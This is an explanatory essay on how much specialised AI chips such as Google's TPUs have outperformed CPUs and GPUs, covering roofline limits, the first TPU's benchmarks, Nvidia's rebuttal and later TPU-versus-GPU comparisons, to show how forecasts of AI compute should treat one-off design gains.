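# How much more performance specialised AI chips can add, and how forecasts should limit it

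## What a specialised AI chip is, and why its speedup matters for forecasts

An AI accelerator is a computer chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster, and with much less energy, than a general-purpose processor. Nearly all large AI systems train and run on such chips. One of the best known is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that the first TPU had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural-network work. Such jumps matter to forecasts of AI progress because the amount of computation a budget buys is one of their main inputs. If chip designers can make another jump like this, forecasts should rise a great deal, but it may be a one-time gain that has mostly been made already.

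### Processors and accelerators

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in a laptop or server. It works through a program's instructions largely in sequence, and much of its circuitry fetches instructions, predicts which will come next and stores recent data for quick access. This design handles almost any task well but excels at very few. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic circuits that work side by side. Engineers built it to compute many pixels at once, and it suits neural networks because they involve a similar workload of enormous numbers of identical calculations that do not depend on one another.

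A custom AI chip is an accelerator designed for neural networks from the start. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the TPU in this class and describes GPUs as chips for highly parallel mathematics more generally. But GPUs have become more specialised. Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, has added tensor cores, which are blocks that multiply whole matrices with one instruction. Such blocks are generally called matrix units, and the TPU has them too. A comparison of a recent TPU with a recent GPU is therefore between two specialised chips.

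According to *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accelerators gain their advantage over CPUs by running many calculations in parallel, storing numbers at lower precision so that each calculation needs fewer transistors, speeding up memory access, and using programming languages that translate AI code efficiently for the chip.

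The chips are used for training and inference. Training sets a network's weights, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by running examples through the network and correcting its errors. Inference uses the finished network to answer a query. Both consist mostly of multiply-accumulates (MACs), in which the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count a MAC as two operations. An operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it performs per second, or FLOP/s. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series, likens the number of operations in a task to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle.

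OpenAI did this kind of count in 2018 for several well-known systems. Passing one image through a ResNet, an image classifier, took 11.4 billion MACs. Multiplying that by two operations per MAC, by three to include the backward pass that corrects the weights, by 1.2 million images, and by 128 passes through the whole set gives about 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that actually delivered 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 29 hours to do them.

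### Why designers turned to specialisation

Each new process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named by a nominal length such as 28 nm or 5 nm, fitted more transistors onto a chip. Moore's law is the observation that the number doubled roughly every two years, a pace that CSET dates from the 1960s to the 2010s. Dennard scaling held that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a chip could have more of them, and switch them faster, without overheating. The essay *Understanding Moore's Law Today* recounts that this rule broke down by the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but heat stopped designers from running them all ever faster. Peake, drawing on a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, reports that CPU performance on a single sequence of instructions grew 52% a year in the 1980s but 3% a year by 2018. While CPUs were improving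 quickly, a specialised chip was a poor investment because the next general-purpose one would soon catch up with it. Once CPU progress slowed, it became worthwhile to devote transistors to circuits for one kind of work.

### The forecasting identity

Most projections of AI compute rest on a simple product:

**compute for a training run = spending × price-performance**

Spending is in dollars and price-performance in operations per dollar. To get the latter from a chip's specifications, one has to spread its price over its working life. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by a research group that tracks AI's inputs, assumed two years. Take an invented chip that costs $30,000 and can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Two years is about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chip can do at most 6.3 × 10²² operations in its life, or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A budget of $100 million then buys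 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and 8.4 × 10²⁵ if the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. (Electricity, networking and buildings would lower both figures.)

Spending drove most of the growth in AI compute in the 2010s. In OpenAI's data, the compute used for the largest results rose about tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers paying for more chips and using them in parallel, and less to better hardware. Performance per dollar has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar nearly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the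 early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

The 49% figure is based on each chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that doubles its rate only by halving the bits scores the same. The figure also depends on prices. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and warns that this makes the TPU look better. A buyer who avoids Nvidia's profit margin gets more computation per dollar even if the technology hasn't improved.

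With prices set aside, hardware improvement has two parts:

**performance gain = transistor gain × design gain**

The transistor gain is the improvement from more, faster or more efficient transistors. The design gain is the total improvement divided by the transistor gain, and it includes the effects of architecture, number formats (how many bits represent each number, and how the chip uses them), software and algorithms. If a new chip does 12 times the work of an old one, and its better transistors account for a factor of 3, the design gain is 4. Any error in the transistor gain therefore causes an error in the design gain. If the transistors really account for a factor of 4, the design gain is only 3. If the new chip costs twice as much as the old one, price-performance has risen only sixfold.

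Better chip design and better transistors can substitute for each other. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that specialised chips on an older 12 nm process can beat 7 nm and 5 nm technology at deep-learning tasks. But the two have different prospects. Transistor gains can be extrapolated from decades of steady, though now slowing, progress in manufacturing. A good deal of the design gain comes from removing circuitry that neural networks do not need, which can be done only once.

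### A one-off gain is not a growth rate

Over a few years, a one-off gain in performance can look identical to compounding growth, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

As a made-up example, suppose that transistors and everything else apart from chip design improve price-performance by 30% a year. The table shows how many times more computation a dollar buys under three assumptions about design. In the middle row, design adds an extra tenfold gain within the first five years.

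| Assumption about design | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further gain | 3.7× | 14× | 190× |
| One more tenfold gain, then nothing | 37× | 138× | 1,900× |
| A tenfold gain every five years | 37× | 1,380× | 1.9 million× |

If chip design produces a tenfold performance gain in the first five years, one forecaster may expect no further gain from design, while another expects a tenfold gain every five years. Both forecasts fit the same record, but they differ by a factor of ten at year ten and by a factor of a thousand at year twenty. Fitting a curve to the first five years can't show which is right, so forecasters need to know where the gain came from and whether the same source can provide more.

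A one-off gain can also be expressed as years of ordinary progress. If price-performance grows 30% a year, a tenfold gain equals just under nine years of progress. CSET similarly equated an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law. However, the gain brings forward the date at which a training run reaches a given size by fewer years, because spending grows as well. If spending doubles every year while price-performance grows 30%, compute grows 2.6-fold a year. A tenfold design gain then brings the date forward by about two and a half years, which is a large but one-time shift for a forecast.

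### Peak and delivered performance

So far "performance" has mostly meant peak performance, which is what a chip's arithmetic circuits could do if they were always busy. Delivered performance is what the chip achieves on a real workload, and it is usually well below the peak. In its 2023 survey, Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% of peak for training. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs when it had no better information.

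Much of the shortfall comes from memory. Weights and data sit in memory outside the arithmetic circuits, and a circuit can do nothing with a number that has not arrived. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the limit into one line:

**delivered rate = min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the memory can supply. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it fetches. Multiplying the two gives the fastest rate of arithmetic that the memory can sustain. A workload is memory-bound if this rate is below the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and compute-bound if it is above. The lower of these two rates is an upper limit on the program's speed, and a poorly written program can run far below it.

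An accelerator with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second needs 250 operations per byte to reach its peak. Suppose it generates text for one user from a model that stores each weight in one byte. For every new word, or piece of a word, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for a single MAC, which is 2 operations per byte. Ignoring all other traffic, it delivers 4 × 2 = 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of its peak. If the chip serves 100 users together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times, which raises the rate to 200 operations per byte and 800 trillion operations per second. With 200 users, the memory could support 1,600 trillion operations per second, but the arithmetic circuits limit the chip to 1,000 trillion.

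Suppose the designers now double the peak rate and leave the memory unchanged. The advertised speedup is twofold, but the workload with 200 users speeds up by only 1.6, and the other two do not speed up at all. The same thing happened with two generations of AMD's Opteron processor, which Williams and colleagues compared. The later one had slightly more than four times the peak rate of the earlier one but the same memory bandwidth. To use the full peak, a program needed 4.4 operations per byte, up from about 1, and programs at or below 1 gained nothing from the higher peak.

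Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applied the same reasoning to current hardware, assuming that a task takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower. For a large open model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, arithmetic limited the speed while the model processed a prompt, and bandwidth limited it while the model generated the answer. To match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI had to assume that the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The 30% figure also accounts for time spent on communication between chips.

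The gap between peak and delivered performance can narrow as well as widen. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast that counted only peak operations would have missed much of that improvement. So a claim about design gain has to specify the workload and whether the figure is peak or delivered.

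A forecast that allows for better chip design also has to specify a starting point. If it allows a tenfold gain over the CPUs that the first TPU replaced, the first TPU already achieved all of that gain. Allowing the same gain over a Blackwell GPU, which already has matrix units and 4-bit arithmetic, would be a bold prediction. The question for a forecaster is therefore how much more performance better design can add to a given baseline chip.

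## The first TPU against the processors of 2015

Google began using the first TPU in its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's design and compares its measured performance with that of the CPU and GPU Google was using in 2015. All but one of the authors had worked on the chip, so the paper is a maker's account of its own product, but it gives enough detail to recompute most of the headline figures and see how much they depend on the baseline.

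### Why Google built it

Google had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but at first it saw little point, because the few applications that could use it could run on spare servers at almost no cost. According to a 2013 projection, Google's data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google bought GPUs to train its networks and started an urgent project to build its own chip for inference. The target was ten times the cost-performance of a GPU.

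The team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) quotes Norman Jouppi, who led the work, as saying that the first silicon shipped with no bug fixes. The short schedule limited the chip's performance because the engineers left out circuits that skip multiplications by zero, many energy-saving features, and a faster memory interface that they later estimated would have doubled or tripled the chip's speed.

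### How it multiplies matrices

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. With inputs 4, 5 and 1 and weights 2, 1 and 3, the running total goes from 8 to 13 to 16. A simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero, then converts the total into the neuron's output. A layer has many neurons that share the same inputs, so computing a layer means multiplying the inputs by a whole matrix of weights.

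The TPU sits on a card in an ordinary server, which sends it data and instructions. The inputs go into a 24 MiB buffer on the chip. The weights come from a separate 8 GiB memory beside the chip and go into the matrix unit. This unit is a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate (MAC) circuits, or cells, each of which holds one 8-bit weight. For example, three cells in one column might hold the weights 2, 1 and 3. The first cell multiplies the input 4 by 2 and passes the result, 8, down to the second. The second multiplies the input 5 by 1, adds the 8 and passes on 13. The third multiplies the input 1 by 3 and adds the 13 to make 16. Meanwhile, each input moves sideways into the next column, where the cells hold the weights of another neuron.

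Once the grid is full, 256 finished sums leave it on every clock cycle. They go into 4 MiB of memory called accumulators, which brings the on-chip total to 28 MiB. Most layers are larger than 256 × 256, so the chip processes them in blocks, and the accumulators add up the partial sums. Another circuit then applies the simple function and returns the results to the buffer as inputs for the next layer.

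Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array, because data moves through it in waves, as blood does when the heart pumps. The chip reads an input from memory once and uses it in many cells, whereas a CPU or GPU typically reads its registers, small stores beside the arithmetic circuits, for every operation. Reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic, so fewer reads save a lot of power.

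Unlike a CPU, the TPU also has no caches or circuits for predicting and reordering instructions. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for computation and 37% for data buffers.

The chip's peak rate follows from the size of the grid and the clock speed, 700 million cycles per second:

**65,536 MACs × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second**

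### What Google measured

The comparison used an 18-core Intel CPU from the Haswell generation and Nvidia's K80 GPU. It compared single dies, or pieces of silicon, and a K80 card contains two.

Google ran six of its own applications, which represented 95% of the TPU's work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as sentences. The other two were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small set of weights across an image or a game board. One of the MLPs helped rank search results, one of the LSTMs was part of Google's translation system, and one of the CNNs came from the Go program AlphaGo. MLPs made up 61% of the workload, LSTMs 29% and CNNs only 5%, although most research on accelerators at the time dealt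 with CNNs.

In many of these applications, a user was waiting for the answer. For the first MLP, the developers required 99% of responses to arrive within 7 milliseconds. This limited how many queries a chip could process in one batch. With a larger batch, the chip uses each weight it fetches for more queries, but every query takes longer.

The table gives the speeds Jouppi and colleagues measured. The three ratio columns include the time the host server spends communicating with the accelerator, but the delivered-rate column does not.

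| Application | MACs per byte of weights | TPU's delivered rate (trillion operations/s) | K80 ÷ Haswell | TPU ÷ Haswell | TPU ÷ K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
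| Geometric mean | | | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Weighted mean | | | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The TPU was no faster than the GPU on LSTM1 but 60 times as fast on MLP1, in large part because the K80 GPU ran MLP1 at a third of the CPU's speed. The geometric mean gives all six applications equal weight, while the weighted mean counts each by its share of Google's workload. The last entry for the weighted mean is the TPU's average speed relative to the CPU divided by the GPU's, 29.2 ÷ 1.9.

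In their abstract, Jouppi and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the TPU is "15X - 30X faster" than the GPU or CPU of its time. The two figures are separate weighted means, 15 against the GPU and 30 against the CPU, rather than the ends of an uncertainty range. The averages therefore don't support a 30-fold lead over the GPU.

Google did not publish what it paid for the chips, so it is not publicly known whether it met its target of ten times the GPU's cost-performance. Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a substitute, because a server's power use correlates with its total cost of ownership. Their main figure excludes the host server's power. By rated power, a server with eight K80 dies needs 1,334 watts more than the host alone, or 167 watts per die. A server with four TPUs needs 357 watts more, or 89 watts per die. The TPU is 13.2 to 15.3 times as fast as a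 K80 die and uses a little over half as much power, so its performance per watt is 25 to 29 times as high. Compared with Haswell, it is 41 to 83 times as high. The second headline, "30X - 80X" per watt, again combines the weighted figure for the GPU (29) with the one for the CPU (83). If the host's power is included, the TPU's performance per watt is only 14 to 16 times the K80's.

These figures are also for fully loaded chips, and most servers rarely run at full load. At a tenth of full load on CNN0, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for Haswell. Still, adding four TPUs to a server with two CPUs could make it run CNN0 80 times faster for less than 20% more power.

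The TPU's advantage was probably larger relative to manufacturing cost than speed alone suggests. Sato and Young cite a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip grows with the cube of its area, because large chips are more likely to contain a defect and fewer fit on a wafer. The TPU's die is less than 331 square millimetres and the K80's is 561, so by this rule the TPU's die would cost about a fifth as much or less. This estimate excludes the memory, the card and the cost of designing the chip.

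### Where the gap came from

Better transistors explain almost none of the TPU's lead. The TPU and the K80 were both 28 nm chips, so the transistor gain is close to 1 and the design gain is close to the full 13 to 15 times. For the same area of silicon, the gain was larger, at least 22 to 26 times, because the TPU's die was much smaller. Haswell was a 22 nm chip, so its process was newer than the TPU's.

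The peak rates differ by more than the measured speeds. A K80 die has 2,496 MAC circuits and ran at 560 million cycles per second, which gives a peak of 2.8 trillion operations per second. The TPU has 26 times as many MAC circuits and a clock 1.25 times as fast, so its peak is about 33 times as high.

The TPU could hold so many circuits mainly because they multiplied 8-bit integers, which takes far less area and energy than multiplying the 32-bit floating-point numbers of the K80. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, give four more reasons for the TPU's lead. It had one large two-dimensional matrix unit, while the K80 had 13 smaller one-dimensional ones. Its systolic design avoided most register reads. Its single processor had predictable timing and could meet a strict deadline more easily than 13 processors could. The TPU also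 left out the features that a GPU needs but a neural network does not.

"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" does not report how much each reason contributed. A comparison with Microsoft's Catapult suggests that custom circuits mattered a great deal. Microsoft deployed Catapult at about the same time and also at 28 nm, but used field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Catapult also multiplied matrices with a systolic design. It had 3,926 MAC circuits running at 200 million cycles per second, and it ran CNNs only 2.3 times as fast as a CPU server. The TPU ran its CNNs 40 to 71 times as fast as a single CPU. The comparison is rough because the networks and servers differed. Google had also started with programmable chips, but dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs.

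The TPU's peak rate was 33 times the K80's, but its lead in measured speed was less than half that. MLP0 shows why. It has about 20 million weights and uses each once per query, so a query takes about 40 million operations. Within the 7-millisecond limit, the TPU processed 225,000 queries per second, which is 9 trillion operations per second, or about a tenth of its peak. The K80 processed 13,461 queries per second, which is 0.54 trillion operations per second, or about a fifth of its much lower peak. Because the TPU used a smaller share of its peak than the K80 did, it was 16.7 times as fast on MLP0 rather than 33 times.

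Slow memory caused most of the waste. The TPU's weight memory supplied 34 billion bytes per second, about a fifth of the K80's bandwidth. At that speed, a new block of 65,536 weights took about 1,350 clock cycles to arrive. Multiplying a batch of 200 queries by the block took only 200 cycles, so the matrix unit could be busy at most 15% of the time. The chip's counters recorded 12.7%. A program needed about 1,350 MACs per byte of weights to keep the unit fully busy, and only the CNNs had that many. Averaged over the six applications, the matrix unit was active in 28% of cycles and was waiting for weights or loading them in another 55%.

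The TPU still beat the K80 on memory-bound networks because it used each weight it fetched for more queries. The K80 had more bandwidth but stored each weight in four bytes, while the TPU used one, so the K80 could fetch about 40 billion weights per second and the TPU 34 billion. To meet the deadline on MLP0, the K80 had to process queries in batches of 16, while the TPU could use batches of 200. The TPU's batches were therefore 12.5 times as large, and it processed about a third more of them per second, which together give its measured 16.7-fold advantage in throughput.

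CNN1 ran at 14.1 trillion operations per second, while CNN0 reached 86. CNN1 did plenty of arithmetic per byte overall, but some of its layers were too shallow to fill the grid, and only about half of the MAC circuits did useful work even when the matrix unit was active. Its last few layers were also memory-bound.

Jouppi and colleagues also modelled alternative designs for the chip. Their model differed from the real chip's counters by 8% on average. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the applications three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed made the CNNs twice as fast but did almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs. Enlarging the matrix unit to 512 × 512 slightly reduced average performance. For instance, LSTM1 uses 600 × 600 matrices, and the existing unit covers each in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. The larger unit needs only four steps, but each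 takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. The matrix unit was therefore already as large as Google's networks could use in 2015, and designers could not repeat the TPU's gain by building more of the same circuits.

### How the result depends on the baseline

The K80 could have run faster than it did in Google's tests. It has a Boost mode that raises the clock from 560 MHz to as much as 875 MHz. Google switched this off because it would have had to supply power and cooling for continuous use, and so could have fitted fewer cards in a server. When the researchers tried Boost mode on LSTM1, performance rose 1.4-fold and power use 1.3-fold. If the other applications had gained as much, the TPU would have been 9 to 11 times as fast as the K80, instead of 13 to 15 times, but its lead in performance per watt would hardly have changed.

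The response limit mattered more. On MLP0 the K80 could handle 36,465 queries per second in batches of 64, with 99% of responses arriving within 8.3 milliseconds. The limit was 7 milliseconds, so only its much slower result with batches of 16 counted. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the TPU would have managed 280,000 queries per second, making it 7.7 times as fast as the K80 instead of 16.7 times. That limit would have been plausible, since the developers of LSTM1 had asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014 before they tightened it to 7. For work without a waiting user, such as processing stored images, the larger batches are the fairer test.

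A TPU can also need very large batches to outperform a GPU. *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units* (Kochura, Gordienko and colleagues, 2018) compared Google's second-generation TPU with a K80 GPU on small images. In inference, the TPU was faster only with batches of more than 40,000 images, and then at most twice as fast.

The CPU was at a greater disadvantage than the GPU. Haswell can do 8-bit arithmetic, but using it well took a lot of programming, and Google had done this for only one of the six networks. That network ran about 3.5 times as fast as its floating-point version, but the published comparison uses floating-point code for all six. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that if every network had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage over Haswell in performance per watt would fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. By the same calculation, its advantage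 in speed would fall from 14.5–29.2 times to about 4–8 times.

On Google's applications, the K80 was 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as a CPU running floating-point code, so a CPU with good 8-bit code might have been about two to three times as fast as the K80. The best alternative to a TPU in 2015 may therefore have been a better-programmed CPU, and the TPU was less than ten times as fast as that. These estimates rest on a single network, and the other five might have gained less from 8-bit code.

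The comparison also covers only inference. The K80 could train networks and do high-precision scientific calculations, and the first TPU could do neither. Google was still using GPUs for training in 2015, so forecasts of training compute can't include the 13- to 15-fold gain for that year.

### Nvidia's reply and the answer to it

Within days of Google's announcement, Nvidia objected to the choice of GPU. Tyson (2017) reported in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that the K80 used a 2009 architecture that Nvidia had never optimised for deep learning. A newer GPU, the Tesla P40, delivered 26 times the K80's inference performance. Google had reported 13 times the K80's performance for the TPU, so by these figures the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU.

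But the two numbers in this division come from different workloads. Google's 13 is an average over six applications. According to The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Nvidia's test used a single network, GoogLeNet, a CNN for recognising images. Google found the TPU 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80 on its own two CNNs. Dividing Nvidia's 26 by these figures puts the P40 about level with the TPU. Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's accelerated computing business, gave The Next Platform a lower figure, 20 times the K80, which would put the P40 slightly behind. The Next Platform also reported that the TPU ran 280,000 inferences per second on GoogLeNet, but in Google's paper that is the rate for MLP0, a much simpler network.

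Even a tie would mean that a GPU had very quickly closed a gap of more than tenfold. TechPowerUp's *Tesla P40* dates the card's launch to September 2016, little more than a year after Google deployed the TPU. At its peak, the P40 could do 12 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers, about four times as many as a K80 die without Boost. It could also do 8-bit arithmetic, which the K80 could not, at about four times its 32-bit rate, or 47 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* suggests that the 8-bit support may be the main reason for the 26-fold gain. The rest came from better software, a higher power limit (250 watts against 150 for a K80 die) and the move from 28 nm to 16 nm, which Tom's Hardware credits with roughly doubling performance per watt.

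So part of Nvidia's gain came from better transistors, and part came from design improvements that the TPU already had. The TPU still led in performance per watt. Its peak speed was about twice the P40's, and it was rated at 75 watts against the P40's 250. If the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU in practice, the TPU was still 1.7 times as efficient by rated power, and if the two were equally fast, it was 3.3 times as efficient. The TPU was made on an older process, so with equal transistors its lead would have been perhaps twice as large. Nvidia's smaller P4 was also rated at 75 watts and, according to Tom's Hardware, had slightly less than half the P40's performance, so its speed was between about half the TPU's and nearly equal to it.

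In *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, the TPU's designers replied to Nvidia that the K80 was the right baseline because it was made with the same manufacturing process as the TPU and Nvidia had announced it six months before the TPU went into service. From 2014 to 2017, Nvidia's GPUs, including the K80, reached the large commercial clouds 5 to 25 months after they were announced. The P40 also lacked error checking for its internal memory, which Google considered essential with so many servers, so Google could not use the card or test its applications on it.

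"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" also argues that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. The paper models such a TPU on the same 28 nm process, but with the type of memory used in the K80. This gave it over five times the memory bandwidth of the real TPU and added about 10 watts per chip. Including the time spent communicating with the host, the modelled chip was 1.9 times as fast as the real TPU by the geometric mean and 3.2 times as fast by the weighted mean. Its performance per watt was 42 to 68 times that of the K80, compared with 25 to 29 times for the real TPU.

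This is a convincing defence of Google's decision in 2013, since Google could not have bought a P40 in 2015 and the K80 was what Nvidia had to offer. For a forecast, though, Nvidia's objection matters more, because it shows how quickly a GPU maker could adopt the most valuable part of the TPU's design. The modelled TPU does little to change that. Its extra speed comes from replacing slow memory with a type that GPUs already had, so it corrects a weakness of the first chip and does not show that further specialisation would bring another gain of the same size.

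## Later TPUs against later GPUs

Google's second TPU went into service in 2017, the year Nvidia first put matrix units in a GPU. In most direct tests since then, TPUs and GPUs of the same date have been within a factor of two of each other in speed per chip. TPUs have often been cheaper to run, but only partly because of better design.

### The V100 closes the gap

Tests of Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, are dated because the chip is several generations old, but they cover the years in which the TPU lost most of its lead. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, which multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. Its peak rate is 125 trillion operations per second, about 45 times that of a K80 die working with 32-bit numbers. To train networks as well as run them, Google's TPU v2 used 16-bit floating-point numbers instead of the first TPU's 8-bit integers. Its peak was 45 trillion operations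 per second. The V100's peak was 2.8 times the TPU v2's, whereas in 2015 the TPU's peak had been 33 times the GPU's.

Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019), in *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, compared the TPU with the V100 GPU on training, with 16-bit multiplication on both. They tested six real networks and thousands of artificial ones, which their program ParaDnn generated by varying the size and type of network. On the real networks, a four-chip TPU board, the smallest they could use, was 3 to 6.8 times as fast as a single V100. Per chip, that is 0.75 to 1.7 times the V100's speed. This slightly understates the speed of a single TPU chip, because the four chips lost some time exchanging data (up to 13% on networks the size of ResNet-50).

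The TPU v2 kept up with the V100 despite its lower peak performance because it used a larger share of that peak. The V100 needed about 139 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its peak, while the TPU needed 75. The TPU also ran the real networks in larger batches, which suit a systolic array.

Software mattered as much as the choice of chip. On ResNet-50, the TPU board was 6.2 times as fast as a V100 running Google's code, but only 4.2 times as fast as Nvidia's published V100 result for its own code. Per chip, the TPU was 1.6 times as fast as the V100 in the first comparison and barely faster in the second. Over seven months in 2018, software updates also made the artificial networks run faster on the same TPU. The 90th-percentile speedup ranged from 1.5 times for one type of CNN to 9.7 times for simple recurrent networks, which process sequences.

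The TPU v3 followed in 2018 with a peak of 123 trillion operations per second, almost the same as the V100's. Both companies entered their chips in MLPerf's standard training tests, which measure how long a system takes to train a network to a given accuracy. On the five tests that both entered in May 2019, the V100 was about 5% faster per chip on average. On Google's own applications the TPU v3 was roughly four times as fast, but mainly because Google's GPU code for them used 32-bit arithmetic, which a V100 runs at an eighth of its peak speed. The TPU v3 did have a smaller die, less than half the size of the V100's after adjustment for the manufacturing process.

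The lead also changed with each product cycle. *Built for Speed* (2020) reports that in MLPerf's 2020 training round, only hardware that Google had not yet released was faster than Nvidia's latest products.

### TPU v4 and the A100 on equal transistors

The clearest test of design is the comparison of Google's TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100. Both are 7 nm chips that went into service in 2020, so the transistor gain is close to 1. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on its chip, compares their published MLPerf training results. In systems with about 4,100 chips of each kind, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast on BERT, a language model, and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet. In separate runs with 64 chips, an A100 drew 380 watts on BERT and 273 on ResNet, while a TPU v4 drew 197 and 206. Multiplying the ratios for speed and power gives the TPU about 2.2 times the performance per watt on both tests. The A100's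 die is also about 40% larger.

So the TPU still had a lead that better transistors can't explain, but that lead was far smaller than the first TPU's 13 to 15 times in speed and 25 to 29 times in performance per watt. The two comparisons are not fully comparable, because the first TPU only ran inference and these tests measure training.

Google's engineers could not fully explain the difference in power, but they suggested several causes. The TPU v4 multiplies in grids of 128 × 128 circuits, so it uses each input 128 times after reading it, while the A100's 4 × 4 grids use each input four times. The A100 switches between thousands of threads, so it needs about 100 times as much register memory as the TPU. The TPU also has four times as much on-chip memory, and the largest block of that memory raises its performance per watt by 24%.

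A custom design doesn't guarantee a lead. Like the TPU v4, Graphcore's chip was custom-built for AI on a 7 nm process. Its peak rate was only about 10% lower than the TPU v4's, but it was less than a quarter as fast in MLPerf.

Specialisation can still bring a big gain on a particular workload. Recommendation models look up many small entries in enormous tables, a task that matrix units handle poorly. The TPU v4 has separate circuits for this, called SparseCores, which take up about 5% of the die. One of Google's recommendation models ran five to seven times slower when its tables were kept in CPU memory instead. That figure does not measure the TPU v4's lead over GPUs. Facebook was training similar models on a system of 128 GPUs, using many of the same techniques.

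Google's TPU v4 had 2.7 times the performance per watt of the TPU v3. Its engineers credit about 40% of the improvement to technology and the rest to design, which on a logarithmic scale means a factor of about 1.5 from technology and 1.8 from design. That is a large design gain for two years of work, but Nvidia was improving its designs too, so most of it did not become a lead over GPUs.

### Ironwood against Blackwell

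For some years after the TPU v4, Google's chips trailed Nvidia's in advertised performance. *TPUv7*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives three reasons. Google preferred reliability to running its chips at their limits. Until 2023 its main AI workload was recommendation, which needs relatively little arithmetic per byte. And Nvidia sells its chips, so it had more reason to advertise peak rates that real workloads can't sustain. Patel and colleagues found that even in tests designed to maximise throughput, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak and Blackwell between 70% and 80%.

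Google then redesigned the TPU for large language models. Its sixth generation, Trillium, has twice the peak rate of the TPU v5p, with the same 5 nm process and a similar area of silicon. The increase came from enlarging the grid in each matrix unit from 128 × 128 to 256 × 256, so almost all of the gain in peak performance is due to design.

But the first TPU already had a 256 × 256 grid. Google switched to smaller grids for the TPU v2 after simulations of CNNs. In those simulations, four small grids did useful work 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for one large grid. Language models have larger matrices than CNNs, but some still don't fill the large grid. In Llama 3 8B, part of the calculation uses vectors of 128 numbers, which can fill at most half of it.

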